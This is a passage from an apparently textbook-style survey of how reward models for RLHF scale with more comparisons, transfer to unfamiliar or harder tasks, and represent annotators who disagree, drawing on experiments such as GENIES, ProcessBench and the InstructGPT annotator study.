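The proof's least realistic assumption for neural networks is that rewards are independent. A real reward model learns from one comparison that, for example, a working link is better than a broken one, and applies this to answers that nobody has compared. The proof assumes this kind of generalisation does not happen, so its limit does not strictly apply to real reward models. Experiments are needed to test whether they follow the same law.

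### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with newer and larger models. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on labels from a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The prompts came from a public website where people compare chatbots. Each of the 1,000 training prompts had 300 pairs of answers, and the researchers raised M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts.

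They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For every M, they tried best-of-n with many values of n and recorded the highest average gold score. They then fitted a + b × f(M) to the results of ten values of M, with four candidates for f. The table shows how much of the variation each explained for the smallest reward model, trained on labels without noise:

| Form of growth | Share of variation explained |
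|---|---|
| √log M | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

This is strong evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M, but it hardly distinguishes √log M from log M. If a and b are adjusted so that the two curves meet at M = 600 and M = 300,000, the curves never differ between those points by more than about 4% of the total rise. For the two larger reward models with noise-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest model.

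The two forms also have similar practical implications. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55, or about 40%. Doubling from 300,000 to 600,000 adds under 3%. These figures leave out p. If p were 0.01, √log(pM) would more than double over the first range, and the final doubling would still add only about 4%. Preference accuracy on Anthropic's assistant data similarly rose by about one percentage point with each doubling of the comparisons. The difference between the two forms would matter at much larger scales. The rise from 600 to a billion comparisons would be 2.0 times the rise observed from 600 to 300,000 under √log M, and 2.3 times under log M.

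The fit is this close from 600 comparisons upwards, so a threshold near 2,000 like the one Gao and colleagues found also seems unlikely here. Newer pretrained models may need fewer comparisons to start improving.

To test the effect of mistakes, the researchers drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the worse answer sometimes won. This changed 33.6% of the labels. For the two smaller reward models, √log M still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation. However, these errors were independent and most likely when two answers were nearly equal, so they tend to cancel out in a large dataset. People's mistakes are often systematic, like those of the annotators who marked down every death in Montezuma's Revenge, and systematic mistakes don't cancel out.

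The law fitted even though the rewards in the experiment did not follow a bell curve exactly, which suggests that it doesn't depend much on this assumption. A bigger limitation is that every increase in M added new prompts as well as new comparisons, so the experiment can't separate the value of more comparisons from the value of more varied prompts. The smallest dataset had 300 comparisons on each of two prompts. Human datasets usually have far fewer comparisons per prompt, and their gains could grow at a different rate.

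The researchers also chose the best n using the gold scores on the test prompts. A developer has no gold scores, so they would sometimes stop too early or too late. The fits show how the highest gain grew, but they don't test whether the divergence at which it occurred grew as log M, which a developer would need to know to set K.

Aouad and colleagues did not use human labels or train a policy. They tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of the 8,192 answers that imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Their theory assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the rewards, so it doesn't cover a program that uses earlier comparisons to decide what to ask next.

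### Choosing the next comparison

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, did train policies and choose comparisons as they went, though again with simulated feedback. Their policy had 9 billion parameters, and the feedback came from a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the ordinary offline version, all the comparisons used responses from the starting policy. In the adaptive version, they updated both the policy and the reward model trained on the comparisons after every 64 comparisons.

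The adaptive version also chose which answers to compare. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 answers. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model predicted the result of every possible comparison, and the program selected for feedback the pair on which their predictions varied most. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would have given the reward model almost no information, so the program would choose "positive" and "Neutral."

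The adaptive version matched the offline version's performance with fewer than 20,000 comparisons, where the offline version used 200,000. This tenfold reduction combines the effects of choosing comparisons by disagreement and using fresh answers. Choosing clips by disagreement had brought little benefit in Atari, but the method may help more with text, where two random answers to a simple question often mean the same thing.

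The saving is less dramatic when measured by quality. If gains grow as √log M, going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises them by only about 11%, so a method that is slightly better at every point can appear to need a tenth of the data. Asghari and colleagues also predict a 1,000-fold saving at a million comparisons. They got this figure by extending the offline curve to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times as many as they had used. They assumed that the share of lost comparisons falls as a power of the number of labels, and another plausible curve could give a very different figure.

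Even with fresh feedback, earlier online methods in these experiments improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues stopped the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which required no extra comparisons. How much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support evidently depends on the training algorithm too.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train language models to produce comparisons on which several preference models disagree. In small experiments with a simulated judge, this increased the share of comparisons on which the models disagreed strongly and their average verdict was wrong. People could then label these comparisons. Like other methods based on disagreement, this search misses mistakes that all the models share.

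### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

More comparisons usually make a reward model more accurate, but greater accuracy doesn't guarantee a better policy after a given amount of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason other than over-optimisation. Suppose a policy usually gives one of three answers, and the reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 in the correct order. Its preference accuracy on these answers is perfect, but reinforcement learning adjusts the policy according to the differences between scores, which are so small that the policy hardly changes.

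The relevant quantity is the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy currently gives. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

1 / ∛variance.

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. Dou and colleagues designed MetaRM to prevent this loss of variance. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the ranking and would pick the answer with 0.52 every time.

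In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on the same number of prompts. The models differed in how many of those prompts had comparisons of the policy's own answers, and the remaining prompts had comparisons of answers from an existing dataset. A gold model labelled all the comparisons. The researchers also made a version of the gold model with compressed scores, which ranked every answer correctly but scored them all similarly. They put all the reward models on a common scale, because otherwise multiplying every score by ten would have counted as an improvement.

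| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold model | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold model | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Policies trained on the compressed gold model improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the gold model. After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from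 only a handful of reward models, including one that the researchers designed to fail, so the exact values mean little.

The five learned models also show that an ordinary accuracy test can mislead. Training on the dataset's answers instead of the policy's raised accuracy on the dataset from 63% to 76%, but lowered both variance and accuracy on the policy's answers. A developer who tested only on the dataset would have preferred the model trained entirely on it. This is another reason to compare the current policy's answers, even if the total number of comparisons stays the same.

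High variance in a reward model's scores speeds up training whether or not the scores are right, but accuracy still affects how long training remains worthwhile. With the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner than with the gold model and sometimes fell. More accurate models also usually reached a given true reward with less divergence.

Razin and colleagues found both effects when they trained several language models on four public reward models. The reward model with the highest variance was also inaccurate. Training with it raised its own score the most but did not produce the highest true reward. The most accurate reward model was not always the best either, and the best one differed between language models. A reward model may give widely different scores to one policy's typical answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so how well it trains the first is only a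 rough guide to how well it will train the second.

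## Reward models tested on tasks unlike their training data

In the gold-model experiments, the test prompts resembled the training prompts, but developers often use a reward model on requests unlike those in the human comparisons it was trained on. Moving from Reddit posts to news articles was a small change of this kind, because both tasks involve summarising. A reward model trained on programming questions has much less relevant training data for scoring answers about history, and more programming comparisons may not help.

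### 69 changes of task

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) wanted to know how a reward model would judge work that is too difficult for people to check. Nobody can measure that directly, so they used as analogies 69 pairs of source and target tasks where people can check the results.

Each example consists of an instruction, a response that follows it and a worse response, so random guessing is 50% accurate. ChatGPT wrote much of this text. The researchers trained reward models on about 650 examples from the source task and tested them on the target task. They used four LLaMA-type language models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, and the results here are for the largest.

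An "extreme" shift makes the target task look very different from the source task without testing for any particular error. A probing shift tests for one specific error, using target examples that separate following the instruction from something that usually goes with it, such as being helpful or sounding human.

| Kind of shift | Source task | Target task |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Python programming | US history |
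| Extreme | Easy pattern puzzles | Hard pattern puzzles |
| Extreme | General instructions and exam questions | Instructions in Spanish |
| Probing | General instructions and exam questions | Instructions that offer $100 for disobeying them |
| Probing | Science questions | Science questions that ask for a wrong answer |
| Probing | Instructions where the better response is shorter | Instructions where the better response is longer |

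The reward models did well on the extreme shifts. After training on Python problems, the largest model got 84% on US history, which was 87% of the best accuracy the researchers got by training on history itself. A model trained on ordinary Python reached 96% of the best accuracy on programming problems in an altered version of the language. A model trained on easy pattern puzzles got 75% on much harder ones.

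It would be natural to conclude that the models had learned what it means to follow an instruction. Clymer and colleagues checked this by testing models trained on the same ordinary tasks against the probing targets:

| Source task | Target task | Accuracy | Accuracy of always picking the likelier text | Best accuracy with training on the target task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Instructions that offer a reward for disobeying | 46% | 48% | 92% |
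| Programming | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 59% | 41% | 94% |
| Programming | Science questions that ask for a wrong answer | 42% | 18% | 95% |
| Pattern puzzles | Questions that invite typical human reasoning errors | 13% | 37% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Questions that tempt the responder to echo the user | 94% | 52% | 97% |

Lack of ability was not the main cause, since a little training on the target task nearly always fixed the problem (last column). The success in the bottom row is surprising because, judging by the researchers' scores, a model trained on general instructions and exam questions got only about 42% on the same target. Perhaps puzzle solutions have no agreeable tone for a reward model to pick up, but the study didn't test this.

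The researchers then collected 15 of the most difficult shifts into a benchmark, nine of them extreme and six probing, and compared seven ways of training a reward model. Mass Mean Shift did best on average. It averages the network's internal activity over good responses and over bad ones, then scores a new response by how far its activity lies along the direction from the bad average to the good one. It still scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts. The researchers chose shifts on which ordinary training did badly, so this failure rate isn't typical.

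Accuracy on the training task poorly predicted which method would transfer. When the researchers trained and tested on the same task, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 94% and Mass Mean Shift 86%, but on the new tasks Mass Mean Shift improved on the untrained model by about three times as much as fine-tuning did. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found a similar mismatch in reward models trained on a weaker model's labels. One training method tied for the best score on Anthropic's harmlessness data but transferred weakly to another safety dataset.

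### A preference for likely text

The fourth column of the table above comes from a baseline with no reward training. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a response, and the baseline picks the response with the higher average log probability. Researchers often report this average as perplexity, the exponential of minus the average, so likely text has low perplexity. For example, if the two tokens of one response have probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and the two tokens of another have probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, the averages are −0.60 and −1.96. The perplexities are 1.8 and 7.1, so the baseline picks the first response.

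Across the 69 shifts, the trained reward models' accuracy correlated with this baseline's at 0.7. The reward models and the baseline also tended to get the same examples wrong. The largest reward model agreed with the baseline on 70% of target examples but was right on only 66%, so it predicted likely text better than it predicted good responses.

This would explain both the successes and the failures. If someone asks for the capital of France, "Paris" is both correct and the likeliest text, so a reward model that favours likely text appears to have learned to judge correctness. If the instruction asks for a wrong answer, "Paris" is still likelier than "Lyon", so the same reward model wrongly scores it higher. In most of the extreme shifts, the subject changes but the better response is still the likelier text, whereas in many of the probing shifts the better response is less likely.

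Why the reward models favour likely text is harder to establish, because their final layer starts out random. Reversing all the training labels would reverse the scores, so nothing in the design favours likely text. The models may learn this preference as a shortcut, since the likelier response in the source data was the better one 78% of the time for extreme shifts and 67% for probing ones. But if this were the cause, the baseline should make more mistakes after training on source tasks where the shortcut works well, and Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relationship (a correlation of 0.2).

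The researchers also trained reward models on tasks where the likelier response was usually worse. The correlation with the baseline then disappeared, but it didn't turn negative, as it should have if the models had learned the opposite shortcut. On what they call weak evidence, the researchers suggest instead that pretraining makes some features more prominent, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, and that a reward model tends to use these whenever they fit the training examples.

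Larger models did better on extreme shifts but, on average, no better on probing shifts. Their mistakes also overlapped more with the baseline's. The largest of the four models was no more than ten times the size of the smallest, a narrow range for judging a trend.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that pretraining shapes a reward model. The study used ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama, to score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models were trained by the same developer on the same comparisons, but the Gemma one scored variations of "Love" highest and the Llama one variations of "Freedom". More generally, the Gemma models favoured words about relationships, and the Llama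 models favoured words about achievement.

The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction training. The researchers also trained their own reward models on identical data and found that the difference was "surprisingly durable" as they added comparisons. One-word answers are an unusual test because ordinary answers give a reward model much more to evaluate. Still, the result supports the idea that reward models give likely text higher scores, and it suggests that more feedback removes this tendency only slowly if the comparisons contain little information about it.

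*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related effect with full answers. Reward models ranked text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did, whichever comparisons they had trained on.

### Margins and connectivity

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a theory of when comparisons are enough to rank new pairs. In this theory, accuracy depends on the margin, which is the gap between the true scores of two answers, and on connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons link the answers that the reward model must rank.

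Suppose a prompt has five answers, A to E, and the reward model can give each of them any score. People compare A with B, B with C, and D with E. Adding 10 to the scores of both D and E doesn't change the model's predictions for these pairs, so the data can't show whether D is better than A. Even a million more comparisons of the same pairs wouldn't show this, but one comparison of C with D would link D and E to the other three answers.

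To put a number on this, imagine changing the scores and ask how visible the change would be in the training comparisons. For any change, calculate

average squared change in the compared gaps / variance of the change across the answers to be ranked.

Connectivity is the lowest value this ratio can take. In the example, raising only D and E gives a numerator of 0, so connectivity is 0. Now link the answers in a chain from A to E and change their scores by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Each compared gap changes by 1 and the variance is 2, so the ratio is 0.5. A slightly different change lowers it to 0.48, the minimum. If people spread their comparisons evenly over the pairs in each pattern, the results are:

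| Pattern | Pairs compared | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Two islands | A–B, B–C, D–E | 0 |
| Chain | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E | 0.48 |
| Star | A–C, B–C, D–C, E–C | 1.25 |
| Every pair | All ten | 2.5 |

The chain and the star both use four pairs, but errors build up along the chain. If every comparison measures a gap with the same noise and the total number of comparisons is fixed, the error in the gap between A and E is typically twice as large with the chain as with all ten pairs, and 1.4 times as large with the star.

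An error in the estimated gap matters only if it reverses the order. If A's true score is 2 points above B's, an error of 1.5 leaves A ahead, but the same error could reverse a gap of 0.5. Pukdee and colleagues combine the two factors in a lower limit on accuracy, which holds for any positive gap k:

accuracy ≥ share of pairs with a true gap of at least k − constant × complexity / (k² × connectivity).

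The complexity term is larger for more flexible reward models and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. If connectivity is halved, it therefore takes about four times as many comparisons to compensate, and no number of comparisons can compensate for a connectivity of zero.

What a real reward model learns from one pair also affects its scores for other answers. The definition allows for this by counting only changes that the reward model can make. A model that could score answers only by length would be well linked by comparisons from any subject, though it would rank answers badly.

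The same definition helps to explain the probing shifts. If two scoring rules, "follows the instruction" and "is likely text", rank the source examples in nearly the same way, comparisons between those examples can hardly distinguish the rules. The rules disagree strongly when someone asks for a wrong answer, so connectivity to that target is very low. Adding source examples of the same kind leaves it low, but a few target examples can raise it. This explanation applies the theory to the older experiments, and Pukdee and colleagues did not test it.

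### Four datasets and one test

Pukdee and colleagues did test the theory on real datasets. They kept Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fixed and trained only a small linear layer on top of it, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four sources. HH-RLHF contains Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF concentrates on safety, SHP comes from votes on Reddit, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They tested all four reward models on held-out UltraFeedback pairs:

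| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but beat both safety-related datasets, possibly because it was much better connected to the test. UltraFeedback did best, with larger margins than SHP but lower connectivity. The researchers conclude that good transfer needs both high connectivity and large margins.

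The results fit the theory reasonably well but are a weak test of it, because two explanatory factors can easily account for almost any ranking of four datasets. The theory also predicts the wrong order for one pair. HH-RLHF had higher connectivity and slightly larger margins than PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy, although the gap is small enough to be chance. The test labels came from another reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how well any of these models predicts human preferences. The datasets may also differ in whose preferences they record, which the theory ignores because it assumes a single true score.

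In the researchers' simulations with 16 artificial items, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped when the margins were large but not when they were small.

### From easy problems to hard ones

The change from easy problems to hard ones matters especially to developers who want AI systems to do work that people can't check. If a reward model trained on easy problems still recognises good solutions to hard ones, people need to give feedback only on the easy ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained on levels 1 to 3 and tested on all five.

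Their reward models learned from labels marking solutions or steps as correct or incorrect, rather than from comparisons. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Scoring steps could help with hard problems because their solutions are often longer chains of steps that also occur in easy problems.

The researchers sampled many solutions to each problem and chose the final answer by weighted vote, giving more weight to solutions that the reward model scored highly. This beat an unweighted vote, by a larger margin on the hard problems. It also beat best-of-n, perhaps because best-of-n relies on a single top score and is more prone to over-optimisation. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on the full test.

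Reinforcement learning helped less with hard problems. These results are for a policy with 7 billion parameters and reward models trained on levels 1 to 3:

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of easy solutions | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on easy problems, rewarding correct final answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on all problems, adding the process reward model | 45.4% | 14.9% |

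The percentages imply about 260 hard test problems, so the gain from 12.2% to 14.9% is about seven problems. With better example solutions, the policy improved from 14.9% to 16.0% on the hard levels, or about three problems. Sun and colleagues point out that this second policy scored 34.0% on the whole test, above the 33.0% of an earlier system trained on all levels. However, most of the second policy's improvement over imitation came on the easy problems.

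In programming, a reward model trained only on introductory problems also helped to select solutions to harder ones. The 34-billion-parameter model fully solved 3.3% of interview-level problems with a single sample and 10.7% with the best of 16. On competition problems, it went from solving none to solving 3 out of 100. These scores are low, and current AI systems solve far harder problems, but the gains show that some of what the reward model learned transferred to harder problems.

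Later tests found that this kind of transfer is uneven. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had mathematical experts mark the first error in solutions to problems ranging from grade school to the Olympiad. A reward model had to find this error, or recognise that there wasn't one. The score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty and correct solutions, so a model can't do well by always giving the same verdict. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, later added a model that looks up similar solved problems and steps before scoring each step:

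| Reward model, each with 7 billion parameters | Grade school | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, automatic step labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen, human step labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Model with look-up | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 |

The Skywork model did slightly better on grade-school problems than the model trained on human labels, but scored less than half as much on Olympiad problems. A developer who tested the two only on grade-school problems would have chosen the wrong model.

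Automatic labelling may explain part of the difference. Math-Shepherd labels each step by how often it leads to a correct final answer, which is reliable only if faulty reasoning rarely reaches the right answer. Zheng and colleagues found faulty steps in 3.5% of the grade-school solutions with correct answers, but in 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH. A reward model that has learned to predict whether the final answer is correct would therefore look accurate on easy problems but miss many errors in solutions to hard ones.

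Looking up similar problems raised the average score from 59.9 to 65.8. The grade-school score rose by 9.0 points and the Omni-MATH score by 6.4, so the gap between easy and hard problems did not close. The researchers distinguish unfamiliar questions from unfamiliar styles of solution. A reward model can fail on a familiar question because a different language model answers it. For example, one language model may set up equations where another lists cases.

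Reward models that write out their reasoning before judging seem to transfer better. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) trained one on about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% as many as in the full human dataset. Although all the labels were for mathematics, it beat ordinary models trained on the full set by 8% on science questions and 4.5% on code. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found a similar pattern in value models, which predict how an unfinished attempt will turn out. Reasoning in words helped more as problems became less like the training data, and it cut the error by more than half on one set of competition problems.

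Writing out its reasoning doesn't guarantee that a reward model will transfer to every kind of task. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained such models in three specialist areas and tested them on chat. Their accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.0% with the paper's new method, but fell from 59.4% to 58.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning on a mixture of the three areas. For agents that act in text-based environments, *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) reports that trained reward models' error rose by an average of 138% on unseen tasks.

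Generalisation also depends on the gap in difficulty between the training and test tasks. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that training on easy questions gave 70% to 100% of the benefit of training on hard ones, but that this share could fall when the gap was large. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) divided questions into ten levels by how well thousands of language models had answered them. Training on one level helped most with neighbouring levels and sometimes made performance on distant levels worse than with no training. Both studies trained models to answer questions, and the ability to check answers may transfer better.

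How well reward models generalise to harder problems depends on the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that language models are generally less accurate at checking answers to problems they find hard to solve. Sudoku was easier to check than its difficulty would suggest, because anyone can inspect the rows and columns of a finished grid, whereas matrix multiplication has no such shortcut. If a reward model trained on easy puzzles can judge hard ones, that is therefore only weak evidence that it could do the same for research proposals, where checking may take as much expertise as writing.

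Developers can also avoid some of the gap between training and test tasks by training on difficult material directly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* used a language model as the judge and got better results from training on problems whose answers are hard to verify (43.4%) than on easily verified ones (41.2%). This requires a judge that is already reliable on the difficult problems.

### Before reusing a reward model

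The most direct way to check a reward model on a new task is to have people label some comparisons from that task. With 100 comparisons, a measured accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and with 400 the error falls to about 2. That is enough to detect a serious failure, as long as the sample includes cases where the right answer isn't also the most likely text. A developer can find these cases by scoring the responses with the base language model and selecting pairs where it gives a higher probability to the response people rejected. If the reward model is right only when the base model is, its overall accuracy is a poor guide to how it will handle unusual requests.

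Connectivity can provide an earlier warning because calculating it requires sample answers from the new task but no new labels. A low value is a reason to collect comparisons on that task before doing anything else, but the labelled test is still needed when the value is high.

Developers can also change one feature of an answer and see whether the score moves when it shouldn't. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models this way, including the leader on a standard benchmark. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Padding correct mathematics solutions from about 170 words to 480 made an older model pick them more often, while several newer ones picked them less often, probably because their developers had tried to remove a preference for length. A bias known from older models may therefore run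 in the opposite direction in newer ones.

Some of these faults are easy to repair. Fein and colleagues averaged the reward model's internal activity separately over hedged and unhedged answers, then removed the component along the difference between the two averages before calculating the score. The method reduced biases related to length, hedging and the position of an answer without a significant loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. It worked poorly for flattery and for preferences between the styles of different language models, which don't correspond to one simple direction in the model's internal activity.

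Researchers still need to compare reward models with people to decide which of the models' preferences are faults. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) varied features such as jargon, vagueness and list formatting, and found that the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The models picked the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people may want a list for some requests, such as ingredients, and not for others, such as condolences.

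If a reward model fails these checks, a few examples from the new task may correct it. Clymer and colleagues replaced 6 of 650 training examples with examples from the new task, and for many shifts this completely changed the result. But a model trained to favour short answers kept doing so even when a tenth of its examples favoured long ones, so developers need to repeat the test after retraining.

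Clymer and colleagues note that if a policy will train on a reward model's scores, the reward model has to generalise well in the worst case, not just on average. An easy way to approximate a worst-case test is to draw a hundred answers to each new prompt and ask people to judge the one with the highest score. If these top-scoring answers are worse than ones picked at random, the reward model isn't ready for the new task, however well it ranks ordinary pairs.

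## Feedback from some people applied to others

A reward model can also fail on a familiar task when its users want something different from the people who gave the feedback. Even comparisons from a representative sample of users won't solve this if the users disagree.

### One reward for two groups

Suppose 60% of an assistant's users always prefer brief answers and 40% always prefer long ones. Its developers collect comparisons from a representative sample of users without recording who made each choice. Brief answers win 60% of the time, so the best-fitting reward under the Bradley–Terry formula scores a brief answer 0.41 higher than a long one (the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4). This reward correctly predicts only the choices of users who prefer brief answers. Collecting a thousand times as many labels would make the 0.41 estimate more precise, but the reward's accuracy would stay at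 60%.

An unrepresentative sample of annotators can hide how poorly a reward model predicts other people's preferences. If all the annotators liked long answers, the model would predict their new choices perfectly but would be right for only 40% of users.

Training a policy on the reward makes the split more lopsided. Suppose the starting policy writes brief and long answers equally often. If β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from that policy, is 1, the best policy writes brief answers 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, it writes them 98% of the time, so the two fifths of users who prefer long answers almost never get them.

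Mixing the two kinds of answer doesn't solve this, as *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) shows with a similar example. A policy that writes briefly 60% of the time, whoever is asking, suits the user in 52% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% for always writing briefly. A policy given each user's preference could satisfy everyone.

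The pooled comparisons don't show that there are two groups, because brief answers would also win 60% of the time if every user picked them with that probability. The developers could tell these cases apart by asking people the same question twice. With two groups, a person's two choices would always match, but in the other case they would match only 52% of the time.

### InstructGPT's left-out annotators

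Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tested whether InstructGPT's reward models could predict the choices of people who had given them no feedback. They divided their annotators into five groups, trained the models on feedback from four and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the left-out annotators' choices and 72.4% of the choices of annotators they had trained on. Two annotators agreed 72.6% of the time.

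A loss of under three points is encouraging, but these annotators had a lot in common. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test in which candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to sensitive requests. It favoured candidates who agreed with its researchers, with a rough threshold of 75% agreement. To cover a range of cultural groups, it also asked candidates which groups they could recognise sensitive speech about. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. Of the 19 annotators who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

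The test also can't detect a disagreement that runs through all five groups. Suppose 24 of the 40 annotators liked brief answers and 16 liked long ones. Each left-out group of eight would include about five who liked brief answers and three who liked long ones. A reward model that always favoured brevity would be about 60% accurate for both the left-out annotators and the rest. The small drop in accuracy is good evidence for Ouyang and colleagues' conclusion that the reward models hadn't just learned the habits of particular annotators, but much weaker evidence that the models suited everyone. Leaving out all the annotators from one region would be a harder test.

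OpenAI also hired some annotators from the same companies without screening them. These annotators judged the finished policies, not the reward models, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training annotators did. The comparison was fairly easy because GPT-3 more often failed to follow the instruction at all, and people with very different tastes can agree that an answer should address the question.

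Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as matching the preferences of their annotators and researchers, not human values in general. To save money, they had only one person label most comparisons, which makes it hard to see where the annotators disagreed. They also question whether the average preference is the right target. For text that mainly affects a minority group, they suggest giving more weight to annotators from that group.

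### Learning what people disagree about

Developers could train a separate reward model for each group, but each would learn from only part of the data, and someone would have to identify the groups first. Barreto and colleagues instead let everyone share most of one model. A single network turns each answer into a list of numbers, called reward features, and each person has their own weights for them:

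reward for a person = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + … 

Suppose the features are length and plain language. A long answer has values of 0.9 and 0.2, and a brief one has 0.3 and 0.6. Someone who weights these features −1 and 1 scores the long answer −0.7 and the brief one 0.3, and so prefers the brief one. Someone who weights them 2 and 1 scores the long answer 2.0 and the brief one 1.2, and so prefers the long one.

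Training needs an extra anonymous label showing which annotator made each comparison. Training adjusts the shared network and each annotator's weights together, using the usual loss. Nobody has to name the features or explain their choices. For a new user, the network stays fixed and only the weights are fitted to that person's comparisons. This is logistic regression, a standard problem that a program can solve reliably with little data.

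Barreto and colleagues also prove a limit on how far performance on the training data can mislead. Suppose m annotators, drawn at random from the population, make n comparisons each. For any given reward model, the difference between its average loss on these comparisons and on the whole population is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm × (W/n + B))],

where g = ln(2/δ). W is the variance of the loss within one person's comparisons, averaged over people, and B is the variance between people's average losses. The loss here runs from 0 to 1. For a reward model fitted to the same comparisons, g grows with the model's flexibility, but m and n play the same roles.

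More comparisons per person shrink only W/n. The term B remains, so with a fixed set of annotators the limit never reaches zero. More annotators reduce the whole expression, roughly in proportion to 1/√m. To see how much this can matter, take W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and divide 10,000 comparisons in different ways:

| Annotators | Comparisons each | Limit on the difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
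| 20 | 500 | 0.148 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

With 20 annotators, the limit would be 0.148 even with unlimited comparisons. Under the formula, the best use of a fixed budget is therefore to ask as many people as possible for one comparison each.

Recruiting and training 10,000 people costs far more than employing 20. Developers who want to learn reward features also need several comparisons from each person, because one gives almost no information about that person's weights. The theory allows for this by assuming extra comparisons for fitting the weights. More importantly, it assumes that annotators are sampled at random. If a company selects annotators who agree with its researchers, hiring more of them won't bring the reward model closer to what the public wants.

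Distinguishing between people isn't always worthwhile. If everyone agrees, personal weights only make the model more flexible, and it may need more comparisons to become as accurate as a model without them.

### Thirty comparisons from a new user

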